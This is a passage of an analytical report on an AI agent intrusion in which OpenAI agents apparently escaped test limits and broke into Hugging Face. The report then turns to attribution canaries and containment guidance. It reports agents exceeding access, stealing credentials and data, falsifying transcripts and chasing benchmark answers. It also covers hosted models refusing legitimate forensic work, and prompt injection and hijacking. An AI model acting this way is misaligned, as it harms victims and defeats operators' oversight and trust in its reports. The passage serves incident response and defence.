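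A six-hour gap between the two companies' timelines is harder to explain. Much of Hugging Face's evidence comes from an outside sandbox that the agents took over and used as a base. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins at 02:28 on 9 July, but OpenAI's table lists the first code execution on that sandbox at 08:30. Hugging Face counted submissions to the sandbox as well as commands, so the earlier entries may be attempts that preceded the takeover, though neither company says so.

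The first contact came even earlier, on 13 May, when an agent in an OpenAI training run used a Hugging Face user's publicly exposed access token to look for a file. On 26 May, other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI says the 26 May activity came from an unrelated research workload and that it has no evidence connecting that activity to the July intrusion. A victim that asks only about the incident it detected would not hear about these earlier events. Hugging Face needed to ask OpenAI when any of its agents had first used Hugging Face accounts without permission.

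### Reconstructing about 17,600 actions

Hugging Face could reconstruct so much because it obtained evidence from a machine it did not own. The outside sandbox was a code-testing application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the public. The sandbox had no direct network path to Hugging Face's clusters, but Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while working to stop the intrusion.

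The analysts matched the log entries to shell commands and to the agents' submissions. They then compared these with Hugging Face's own logs, including those from its data-processing machines. The agents had encrypted payloads and split them into pieces, and the analysts used AI models to decipher most of them. They grouped the results into about 6,280 clusters.

The replay page for Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* gives the exact total as 17,613. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks it down by day.

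| Date | Reconstructed actions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21% |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 6% |

The total includes more than what the agents did inside Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first got confidential data out of a production machine at 04:38 on 11 July, so at least 4,914 of the actions, or 28%, came before that. The total is also a minimum, because Hugging Face retrieved only some of the logs.

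Without the sandbox logs, Hugging Face would have known little about 9 and 10 July. Its own systems recorded only what reached them, so they missed what the agents were preparing elsewhere. Most victims can't count on finding an intruder's logs on a third party's machine.

SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes how another outside group, a threat-intelligence team, came across two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents had stored tools, command output and stolen files. The team catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them. The uploads span eight hours and 36 minutes, about 8% of the campaign, but they fall in the period when the agents were rapidly gaining access.

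### When AI models refuse the evidence

Hugging Face wanted to use language models to read the log because it contained more than 17,000 events. The responders first tried leading models hosted by other companies. They had to submit real attack commands, malicious code and traces of the intruder's control channel, and the providers' safety filters blocked these requests because, according to Hugging Face, the filters couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

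The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the credentials in the logs never left the company.

It isn't clear how much harm the refusals did. Hugging Face does not name the providers or say how long it spent on the failed attempts. If it lost only an afternoon, the harm was minor. A smaller company with no suitable hardware might have had to read the log by hand or pay someone else to do it, which would have delayed the search for the operator. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing a model for this purpose before an incident, and says it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

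### The same agents seen from both sides

Even with the logs, Hugging Face could see only part of what the agents were doing. Its timeline refers to "the agent", as if there were only one. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' messages and transcripts, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board they had improvised on OpenAI's package server. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

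Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. This was a sensible inference given what it could see, because the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related benchmark. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary, notes that this cautious wording about a link replaced a stronger statement about answer keys. OpenAI also describes the agents as trying to find or steal the answers.

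Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers, but they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They were apparently mistaken, since Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented that check.

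This explanation seems better supported because it draws on over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. It would be almost impossible to reach from the victim's records, because an agent that downloads a benchmark dataset to copy the answers leaves much the same trace as one that downloads it to study the scoring.

The operator could also see the faulty tasks that contributed to the agents' behaviour, whereas Hugging Face could see only the consequences. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of its 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some were probably impossible because of an oversight by the benchmark's developers.

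The operator's evidence also has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable, and a small part of the relevant activity was missing from their data. They also found small falsifications by agents in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, such as making it appear that an agent had run a different command. OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements may be about different copies of the record.

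The two companies have good reason to compare records. If a transcript shows an agent listing files and Hugging Face's server shows the agent downloading a database at the same second, someone has to explain the difference. An agent would have to alter records at both companies to hide the download. That is possible, since agents gained administrator rights on parts of both networks, but it is much harder than altering one transcript.

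### How long it took to make the connection

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* cites a Reuters report that about a week passed before the agent was identified as the attacker. OpenAI's own dates show that the length of this delay depends heavily on when the count starts.

| Starting event | Date | Days until OpenAI made the link on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in other workloads get around the limits on internet access | 26 May | 55 |
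| Alert for the port scan | 27 June | 23 |
| Agents reach the internet again after the rebuild | 8 July | 12 |
| First confidential data leaves Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | 9 |
| Last action that Hugging Face recovered | 13 July | 7 |
| Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 16 July | 4 |
| Alert for the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure | 19 July | 1 |

"About a week" is right if counted from the end of the attack. Tom's Hardware dates the start of the incident to around 9 July, which would make the gap 11 days. For a victim, the most relevant figure is probably nine days, because it is counted from the first loss of confidential data.

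The UK's AI Security Institute got an alert three days after its agents' first unsanctioned action, and it then found the cause almost at once. The comparison is rough, but the institute was watching a machine it knew hosted an attacking agent, and it didn't have to match its evidence with another organisation's.

Nearly all of OpenAI's delay was the time it took to recognise the attack. Once it had made the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. A rule requiring faster notification would have changed little here, because OpenAI could not report an attack it did not know about.

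It is unclear whether OpenAI could have recognised the attack as the work of its own agents on 16 July. Hugging Face's disclosure described a swarm of agents, built on what looked like a security-research harness, that had attacked over a weekend. OpenAI had been running a large hacking evaluation that same weekend, on a network where agents had broken into a server not long before. The resemblance is striking in hindsight, but at the time OpenAI had just repaired the server, and the description also fitted other laboratories and criminals with a good open-weight model.

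Still, checking would have taken little effort. When an operator of powerful agents reads about an attack like this, it should ask whether the attack affected its data and also search its own agents' outgoing traffic for the victim's name. OpenAI's agents had been trying to fetch material from Hugging Face since 8 July. The search might also have returned legitimate downloads, but a hacking test that was supposed to have no internet access should not have produced any traffic to Hugging Face.

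### Tracing an agent through what it reads

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection partly by luck, and Chocron and colleagues want a procedure for making such connections. They argue that existing methods can solve individual cases, but that each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, which will soon be impractical because there will be too many agents.

Chocron and colleagues' protocol uses canaries, distinctive pieces of content that an investigator plants where the agent will read them. The agent passes what it reads to the model, so the canary should appear in the vendor's log next to the account that made the call. The investigator, whom they call the authority, acts for the victim and could be a law-enforcement agency, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure provider.

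1. The victim reports the agent's behaviour to the authority.
2. The authority draws up a set of possible canaries and secretly picks some of them.
3. It places these in content that the agent is about to read, such as a support message or a web page.
4. It notes when the agent reads the content.
5. It sends the canaries and a narrow time window to the vendor.
6. The vendor searches its logs for model calls that contain enough of the canaries, and returns the matching sessions and accounts.

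The simplest canary is a string of characters, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19. The six characters after the hyphen can each be a letter or a digit, which allows 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, combinations. Suppose a million other codes in the same format pass through the vendor's log during the time window. The chance that one of them matches the canary by accident is about 1 in 2,000.

A malicious operator can defeat this by having a program rephrase everything before it reaches the model. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues propose semantic canaries, made of properties the agent needs for its task, such as the combination of topic and tone in a phone call, or the subject, layout and style of a web page. If the operator's program strips these out, the agent can no longer do its job properly.

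A semantic canary is less distinctive than a code, so the authority needs several. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100,000 sessions are active during the window and that each property occurs by chance in 5% of unrelated sessions, independently of the others. On average, 12.5 unrelated sessions would match three properties, but only about 0.6 would match four. If a shorter window contained a tenth as many sessions, only 1.25 would match three properties, so it helps to know precisely when the agent read the content.

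Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on agents that communicate with people, browse the web and carry out cyber operations. They report that strings gave near-perfect detection when the operator wasn't trying to evade it. They also report that semantic canaries survived attempts to transform them, and that the search is practical at the scale of a large vendor's logs.

The protocol has limits, most of which Chocron and colleagues state. It doesn't cover an operator that runs the model on its own hardware, because no vendor has a log to search. Hugging Face could not rule out such an attacker on 16 July. The protocol also fails if the vendor colludes with the operator or is under an intruder's control. It works only while the agent is still active, because somebody has to be able to give it content to read. The vendor can identify only an account, so if someone is using a stolen API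 key, that account will presumably belong to the key's owner.

Correctly matching the activity to a deployment doesn't show what caused it. The account might belong to a criminal, a company whose agent malfunctioned, or a company whose agent was hijacked by an adversary. The responder still needs the operator's record of the agent's trajectory to tell these cases apart.

### Would canaries have worked at Hugging Face?

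Chocron and colleagues use the Hugging Face intrusion to illustrate the problem, but it fits their protocol awkwardly. In the protocol's favour, the agents constantly read data returned by Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face had plenty of places to plant a code. A canary would also have got past the outside sandbox, whereas tracing the network traffic back would have led to a Modal customer, another victim.

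OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator. The protocol relies on the vendor keeping an investigator's request secret from the operator, but that secrecy offers little protection when they are the same company. It also relies on the vendor searching the right log. A team that handles abuse by customers would normally search customers' accounts, but these agents were running in an internal research environment. If that team found nothing, Hugging Face might have wrongly ruled out OpenAI. A request to an AI developer therefore has to cover the developer's own training and evaluation runs.

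The stolen credentials were unique strings that Hugging Face knew it had lost, so they served as accidental canaries when OpenAI found them in files its agents had left behind. Hugging Face could have used them this way deliberately. Old credentials were harmless once replaced, so it could have sent a list of them to the main AI developers on 16 July and asked them to search for matches. A search might have missed some copies because the agents encrypted part of their material, but the agents had also posted Hugging Face credentials on their message board at OpenAI.

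This could be useful sooner than the full protocol because it works after the attack is over and needs no special content. But it requires a contact at each developer who will act on a list from a stranger.

### Would it have helped to know whose agent it was?

By 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an agent had attacked it, but it did not know who ran the agent or that nobody had ordered the attack.

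This probably made little difference in the first hours of the response. Hugging Face closed the flaws, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It would have had to do the same against a human intruder. Willison quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that attacks at machine speed make ordinary weaknesses a bigger problem for defenders, since agents can test more paths and replace failed ones faster. This speed is a reason to respond quickly, whoever is responsible.

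The stolen data was still at risk despite the lack of malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents left stolen files in public repositories, where the threat-intelligence team found them largely intact and a criminal could have copied them.

The case for the other answer is that an operator can stop its agents at the source, whereas a victim can only block one route at a time. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping runs five and a half hours after its alert. If Hugging Face had noticed the first leak at 04:38 on 11 July and reached OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI had reacted as quickly as it did on 19 July, OpenAI would have begun stopping the runs shortly after 10:00. That was six hours before the agents first ran their own commands on a production machine. No victim is likely to be that quick,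 but even a call late that evening could have prevented much of what happened on 12 July.

Warning the agents directly seems to be a poor substitute for contacting their operator. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent reconstruction from public evidence, reports that the agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face.

A victim that doesn't know who operates the agents may also misread the end of an attack. The number of reconstructed actions halved on 12 July and fell again on the 13th, but the defenders may not have caused the drop. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish. If an operator starts new runs, the attack may resume. On 19 July, agents in a separate run at OpenAI regained administrator access using key material that earlier agents had left behind.

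Not knowing the operator can also have political consequences. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and when OpenAI came forward it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier on Security suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

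Once the operator is known, the victim still has to decide how far to believe the operator's explanation, because a company that had ordered an attack could also call it a test that went wrong. Hugging Face's chief executive said on 21 July that he strongly believed there was no malicious intent. He then had little evidence beyond OpenAI's explanation and the agents' evident interest in benchmark data. The later evidence supports him, but Wijk and colleagues did not begin work at OpenAI until 29 July.

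## Containing an incident before its cause is known

Hugging Face and OpenAI needed days to work out what had happened in July 2026, but a responder has to begin containment (the steps that stop an incident from spreading) within minutes or hours. On the build server from the earlier sections, the night-time connection may still be carrying data out while someone reads the trajectory, so the responder has to act before ruling out any of the four causes.

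Most companies have two playbooks, or prepared procedures, for a misbehaving server. Engineers use one for software failures, and the security team uses the other for intrusions.

| | Internal failure | External compromise |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Stop the job | Isolate the affected machines from the network |
| Credentials | Leave them alone | Revoke and replace them |
| Damaged system | Roll back to the last working version | Copy disks and memory before changing anything |
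| Search | Look for a bug in the code, settings or prompt | Look for other footholds, such as new accounts |
| Restart | When the repaired job passes its tests | When no sign of the intruder remains |

### What goes wrong with the wrong playbook

Suppose the engineers treat the connection as a malfunction, but an intruder with a stolen administrator's password is responsible. They stop the agent, which the intruder never needed. Then they restore the server from the previous night's copy, which erases the host records that would have shown how the intruder got in. The password still works, so the intruder can log in to the restored server.

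If an adversary hijacked the agent, stopping it ends the hostile commands, but any access token the agent has already sent out remains valid. If the text the adversary planted is in the agent's saved notes, the agent will read it again when it restarts.

When an agent has acted on its own, isolating the build server may not stop it, because the model usually runs on a provider's machines and the harness may run on another server. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop raised this problem. An agent can reach several tools and connected services, so it may carry on after the security team isolates one machine. Replacing the credentials may not help either if the harness automatically fetches the new ones from the company's password store.

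The agent may also repeat its behaviour after a restart. When OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July and resumed testing, its agents reached the internet again the next day.

Even so, parts of the intrusion playbook are useful when there is no adversary. An agent acting on its own can leave a foothold, as OpenAI's agents did when they left key material behind, and a team that only debugs the agent's prompt will not find it.

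The two playbooks may soon have separate official texts. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a Part A of its incident response guide that would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and possibly a Part B that would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Separate parts would allow more specific advice, but both would need the same instructions for the first hour.

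### Working out the choice

A calculation with invented costs shows how the choice depends on the probability of an adversary. Stopping only the agent costs 1 if no adversary is present, mostly in lost work, and 100 if one is. Isolating the machines fully and replacing their credentials costs 10 either way. If p is the probability of an adversary, the expected cost of stopping only the agent is:

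1 × (1 − p) + 100 × p = 1 + 99p

This equals 10 when p is 9 ÷ 99, or about 9%. Above that, full isolation is the better choice.

In the earlier example, an alert that matched one of the agent's tool calls had a 3% chance of coming from an outside intruder and a 14% chance of coming from a hijacked agent. A team that counts only the intruder gets an expected loss of about 4 and stops the agent. Including the hijacked agent raises the probability of an attack to 17% and the expected loss to about 18, which reverses the decision. The mistake is easy to make because a match with the agent's tool calls feels like proof that there was no attack.

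The decision can change again as evidence comes in. The table reuses the invented figures from earlier, in which a search finds 70% of planted instructions when the records are good and 30% when they are poor.

| What the team knows | Probability of an adversary | Expected cost of stopping only the agent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the alert | 42% | 43 | Full isolation |
| The alert matches a tool call | 17% | 18 | Full isolation |
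| A match, and nothing found in good records | 8% | 9 | Stop only the agent |
| A match, and nothing found in poor records | 13% | 14 | Full isolation |

Searching for signs of compromise takes time, so a team in this position should isolate the machines first and reconnect them if a thorough search finds none. A team with poor records has to keep them isolated for longer.

The 9% threshold depends entirely on the assumed losses. If the server also builds urgent software fixes and isolating it carries a loss of 30, the threshold rises to 29%, and stopping the agent is enough at a probability of 17%. If missing an adversary carries a loss of 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.9%, and the 3% chance of an intruder justifies full isolation by itself. The loss of 1 for stopping an agent when there is no adversary may also be too low, given what OpenAI's agents left behind. Raising it to 5 lowers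 the threshold to about 5%.

These consequences are hard to estimate well in the middle of the night. Saul advises companies to build a containment decision tree beforehand, covering what they can isolate without breaking production and what harm doing nothing would cause.

The team may also be able to stop the agent and revoke only the credentials it could reach. Suppose the loss from this option is 3 with no adversary, 15 if the agent was hijacked and 100 if there is an outside intruder. The expected loss is 0.83 × 3 + 0.14 × 15 + 0.03 × 100, or about 7.6, which is lower than for either of the other options. This assumes that revocation deals with most of the harm from a hijacking. If the agent has already installed a startup program or sent out other secrets, the loss from a hijacking could easily exceed 15. Above about 32, full isolation is better again.

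### Steps that are right under every cause

Some steps make sense whichever of the four causes turns out to be responsible. A reasonable order is:

1. Block outgoing traffic from the agent and the server, except to the machine that stores the logs.
2. Pause the agent from outside, and stop the scheduler from starting it again.
3. Copy everything that a restart would erase, including the machine's memory, the sandbox, the trajectory and the agent's saved notes.
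4. Revoke every credential the agent could have read, even if the logs don't show that it used them.
5. Look for anything that would outlast the agent, such as startup programs, scheduled jobs, new accounts and messages to other agents.
6. Check other agents that share its task, tools or memory.
7. Warn the owners of any outside systems that the traffic reached.
8. Before restarting, repeat the recorded action safely and confirm that the controls now block it.

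Blocking traffic comes first because it takes seconds and stops data from leaving, whether an intruder or an agent is sending it. If the cause is only a mistyped address, the company loses little by having blocked the traffic.

The team should revoke credentials even though this would be harder to justify if it knew the cause was an ordinary fault, because it can't yet rule out theft and replacing a few credentials usually takes little work. It should copy the logs first, since revocation may lock the responder out of a log held by an outside service and also warns an intruder, who may start deleting evidence. If copying would take hours, the team should revoke first and accept some loss of evidence.

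The UK's AI Security Institute followed both playbooks in its July incident. It ended every test run and isolated the machines well before it knew everything the agents had done.

### Stopping the agent without losing the evidence

An agent's working state includes the text the model has received, the commands still running, the files in its sandbox and the machine's memory. Killing the agent erases some of this, and many operators' systems then delete the sandbox automatically. But the agent can keep acting while the responder copies everything first. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds.

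Asking the agent to stop is a poor way to contain an incident because it gives the model another turn, in which it may run more commands or clean up its files. The agent may also have read planted instructions to ignore such requests.

Pausing the agent from outside is usually safer. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, the software that manages the machine can freeze it and save its memory and disk. The harness can instead block all further tool calls and leave the conversation intact. But blocking tool calls doesn't end a command that is already running, and freezing one machine doesn't stop programs the agent has started on another. The saved memory may contain working credentials, so the team has to protect the copy.

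Official and industry advice conflicts on when to contain an incident. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, calls for "forensic copies before containment". The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 call for automatic shutdown of affected runs, according to the National Law Review. A team can follow both literally only if it has made the copies before the shutdown.

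If the harness already sends its full records to a separate machine, killing the agent destroys only the sandbox and the memory. Storing full records is expensive, and the Coalition acknowledges that limited resources may restrict what an operator can keep. It recommends deciding on retention when designing the system.

In the remaining cases, responders should base containment on the type of harm. If an agent is deleting data, an automatic control should kill it at once, even though evidence will be lost. If it is only reading or sending data, blocking its network access removes most of the danger and leaves time to copy the evidence.

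### What the guidance prescribes

Four recent documents cover containment for AI agents. The newest is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA released on 16 October 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, "super intelligence" here means AI, because an executive order now requires the term in official communications.

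The second, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), came out around the start of May. Six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it. The other two are the Coalition's framework and the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), where AI-IRS stands for AI Incident Response System.

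| Document | Main assumption about the cause | Containment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 practices | An agent acted without instructions | Shut down the affected run, pause similar agents, revoke credentials and rebuild | Model weights, environments, logs and rejected actions |
| May 2026 guidance | An adversary compromised the agent, or the agent became unpredictable | Restrict permissions automatically, or roll back | Logs that the agent can't alter |
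| Coalition for Secure AI | Usually an adversary | Depends on the system; for agents, disable tools | Copies made before containment |
| AI-IRS | An attack or a malfunction | Isolate the smallest affected part | Continuous records of decisions and dependencies |

#### The October 2026 practices

The October document covers agents that nobody directed to misbehave, but its response steps are much like those for an intrusion. According to the National Law Review, operators should revoke any credentials the agent accessed, rebuild compromised environments, remove code backdoors and hidden communication channels, and investigate similar agents. This is probably the best evidence that responders don't need to know the cause before taking the first steps, since the agencies chose these steps after assuming there was no adversary.

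According to The Vanguard USA, the triggers in shutdown policies should include control failures, monitor outages and tampering with monitors, as well as unintended activity. An intruder, an agent or a software fault could disable a monitor, and the operator can stop the run before finding out which one did.

Before restarting the agent, the operator should rebuild from verified copies of the model, harness and tool settings, then check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. The operator should also verify that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by reissuing the recorded commands in a safe copy of the environment and checking whether the controls block them. This is much easier than replaying a run to find out why the agent acted, because the model doesn't have to choose the same commands again.

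If the incident happened during training, the agencies also want the recovery to avoid reinforcing the behaviour or making future problems harder to detect. For example, a model that is penalised whenever a monitor flags it may learn to avoid being flagged rather than to avoid the misconduct.

The practices are voluntary, and the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. A company that rents its model from a provider can't preserve the weights itself, so it would have to ask the provider to keep that version available.

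#### The May 2026 guidance

The six agencies list both malicious exploitation and unintended behaviour among the risks, but they recommend different remedies for each, much as conventional playbooks do. They advise operators to develop and test incident response procedures for "agent compromise". They advise developers to build in a way to return to a known good version if an agent behaves unpredictably. An operator that followed this advice closely could have a tested response to hijacking but only a rollback for an agent that misbehaves without being hijacked. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six, has given broader advice that response plans should cover failures, misuse and loss of control, according to the magazine New Business.

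Other parts of the guidance work whatever the cause. The agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. They also recommend credentials that expire when a job ends, which would make the revocation step above much easier. Finally, they advise giving agents no write access to logs and having a human review any request to delete logs.

Restricting an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a news report about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes too early. The agent had removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. To restore that customer's place, the gym would have needed its own record of the original list.

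#### The Coalition's framework

The Coalition aims its framework at "AI system exploitation" and assumes an adversary in most of its advice. Its initial triage includes sorting the incident by attack category, and its investigation steps include identifying the actor. When an agent acted on its own, it isn't obvious which category or actor to name.

It does list "rogue agentic AI" as an incident type and gives the example of an agent that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks". But the example doesn't show whether the agent malfunctioned or followed a planted instruction, and a responder in that house would also have difficulty telling which had happened.

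The Coalition's containment advice depends on the type of system. For a system that looks up documents, the Coalition recommends quarantining the data sources. For one with memory, it recommends resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. If an adversary poisoned that memory, purging it removes both the threat and the main evidence of it, so it is essential to follow the Coalition's rule and copy the memory first.

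#### Japan's AI-IRS

The Japanese institute comes closest to accepting that responders can't tell the cause from the first alert. It notes that they often detect an AI incident as an ordinary cybersecurity incident and only later connect it to the AI.

The institute is also the most worried about stopping too much. It rates systems on observability (how well the operator can see what the AI is doing) and controllability (how precisely the operator can intervene). An operator with good controllability but poor observability tends to take excessive measures because it can't tell which part is at fault. The institute wants operators to isolate the smallest possible part of the system, for instance by disconnecting one outside service or switching to another model while everything else keeps running.

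In one hypothetical scenario, a production-planning agent reads a report containing a planted instruction and orders an unauthorised shipment at night. In the good outcome, another AI finds the abnormal command in the agent's log, and a policy engine blocks only that shipment.

Containing only the smallest affected part is attractive when isolation is expensive, as in the calculation where it cost 30, but that part is hard to identify before anyone knows the cause. If an outside intruder sent the order through a stolen account, blocking one shipment leaves the account open. The institute's own scheme implies that an operator with poor visibility should isolate more, at least at first.

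The institute also imagines an "AI as an Incident Judge" that infers the cause and selects the narrowest containment. Such a system could respond faster than a person, which matters if an agent can do serious damage in seconds. But it would have to read the suspect agent's logs, which may contain text written to manipulate it. The Coalition warns that attackers may target AI forensic tools, and the October practices tell operators to treat an agent's outputs as possible attacks on the monitor. An AI judge could reasonably be allowed to tighten containment at once, with a person approving any loosening.

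### Has anyone tested these procedures?

No one appears to have published exercise results for any of the four documents. The May guidance tells organisations to test their procedures, and the Coalition recommends discussion exercises every quarter along with practical drills. Japan's scenarios compare a prepared company with an unprepared one, but both outcomes are fictional. The Japan AI Safety Institute says in a summary that its document isn't a list of best practices.

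NIST's plans are also at an early stage. MeriTalk says a proposed community of AI incident responders could use workshops and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined incident. In-Q-Tel (2026) already has a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting, but it would show how people make decisions under pressure rather than whether a containment procedure works.

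Many exercises would also miss the hardest part, which is responding before the cause is known. The Coalition suggests simulating prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft. If the organisers announce a prompt injection drill, the team already knows the cause. A better test would give several teams the same alert and first hour of evidence, with a different hidden cause for each. The organisers could then check whether each team's first steps limited the harm and preserved the evidence it later needed.

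### Who should lead

Security staff usually have the firewall, host and login records, while the people who develop or run the agent have its trajectory and harness settings. Each group tends to favour the explanation it knows best. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations early after the evidence failed to reach the right people in time.

The Coalition for Secure AI offers a sample division of roles. An incident commander has final responsibility for declaring an incident and taking a model offline, and an AI engineer carries out both. The engineer has final responsibility for the technical investigation, and the commander is only consulted. Putting the engineer in charge of the investigation seems reasonable once the team knows the model is at fault. Before then, it leaves engineers to judge a system they may have built, and the sample gives security analysts no separate role.

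A security responder should probably be the incident commander until the team has good reason to discount an adversary, because missing an attack usually does more harm than wrongly suspecting one. A model engineer should act as deputy and see all the evidence from the first hour. The engineer can tell the commander when a strange command is normal for the agent or a harmless-looking one is abnormal, but shouldn't be able to veto a decision to pause the agent.

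AI developers could reasonably object that most of their alerts come from their own agents, and that a security officer who doesn't understand training may halt an expensive run for nothing. One answer is to agree in advance on how to weigh a needless halt against a missed attack, use that to set a threshold for the probability of an adversary, and hand command to the engineers once the probability falls below it. The October practices also require senior leadership to be satisfied with the risk before a run resumes, so neither group can restart the agent alone.

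These measures don't help if the only person awake can't stop the agent, so the responder on duty needs permission to pause it without calling anyone. The Coalition recommends deciding before an incident who may disable or roll back a system.

A company that buys its agent as a service may have no model engineer to appoint. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's workshop identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities. For containment, the contract should at least name someone at the vendor who can suspend the agent at any hour and preserve its records.

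## Classifying and reporting an incident whose cause is disputed

Once a company has contained an incident, it has to record and report what happened, often before its staff agree on the cause. Suppose the agent on the build server has sent an access token to an outside address. The security team has found a suspicious sentence in a repository and thinks an adversary used it to hijack the agent. The engineers think the agent would have sent the token even without that sentence. If the company records an attack, the case goes to its security officer, its insurer and perhaps a government agency, whereas a recorded malfunction may lead only to a request to fix a prompt.

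The label also affects what other companies learn from an incident. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)*, a legal commentary on the agent incidents disclosed in July and August 2026, warns that treating these incidents as one kind of event will lead to the wrong remedies.

When the cause of an incident is disputed, a company has a motive to blame an adversary. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk at NIST's May workshop by the head of the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, calls AI security "commercially simpler" because companies already work together on it. Accidents and malfunctions are more awkward, since the data a company collects to make its product safer can also help someone suing over the product.

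A company can also have a motive to do the opposite, because it may have to disclose a security incident but not a badly behaved model. A comment in Global Security Mag, *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem*, alleges that OpenAI first classified one incident as misalignment, meaning that the model pursued something its developers didn't want. In that incident, agents had set up an unapproved communication channel. According to the comment, the public heard about it only when researchers published their findings. The comment relies on research by Keeper Security, which sells access controls, and it is weak evidence for what OpenAI decided or why, though the incentive it describes is real.

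### What counts as a control incident

The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA gave US companies an official name for incidents that an agent causes by itself. According to ExecutiveGov, the document follows from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which asked NIST to add AI to existing incident response doctrine. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence wrote it with NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA, and members of a NIST industry consortium commented on it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that CISA said the practices are meant for organisations working with highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones "with reduced safeguards".

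The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these limits, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or to ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. A "near-miss" is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

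The definition doesn't require harm or a computer break-in. The examples the National Law Review takes from the document include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and control of physical equipment. They also include an agent exploiting a weakness left by human error, so an underlying ordinary fault doesn't disqualify a case.

The agencies treat an action as instructed by an adversary if it results from prompt injection or from a backdoored model, which is one that somebody has altered to misbehave when it meets a hidden trigger. A hijacked agent may therefore break every limit its operator set without causing a control incident.

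The agencies contrast this with the definition of an incident in federal law, 44 U.S.C. § 3552(b)(2). They describe a system or its information as the target of a cybersecurity incident, and the AI system as the source of a control incident. They acknowledge that the two can overlap, for example when an agent breaks into another company.

The overlap is probably much wider than that example suggests. The statutory definition, which NIST's general guide also follows, does not mention sources or targets, and a breach of security policy is enough to meet it. An agent that opens a forbidden tunnel from its own operator's server has breached such a policy, so the event meets both definitions. The clearest exceptions are actions outside computer security and actions that cross a limit nobody had written into a policy.

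### Three invented cases

In the first case, the operator asks the agent to repair a failing test. Nothing the agent reads contains a planted instruction. The agent decides that an outside service would help and opens a tunnel that company policy forbids. This is a cybersecurity incident under the statute, and also a control incident if the tunnel counts as "significant".

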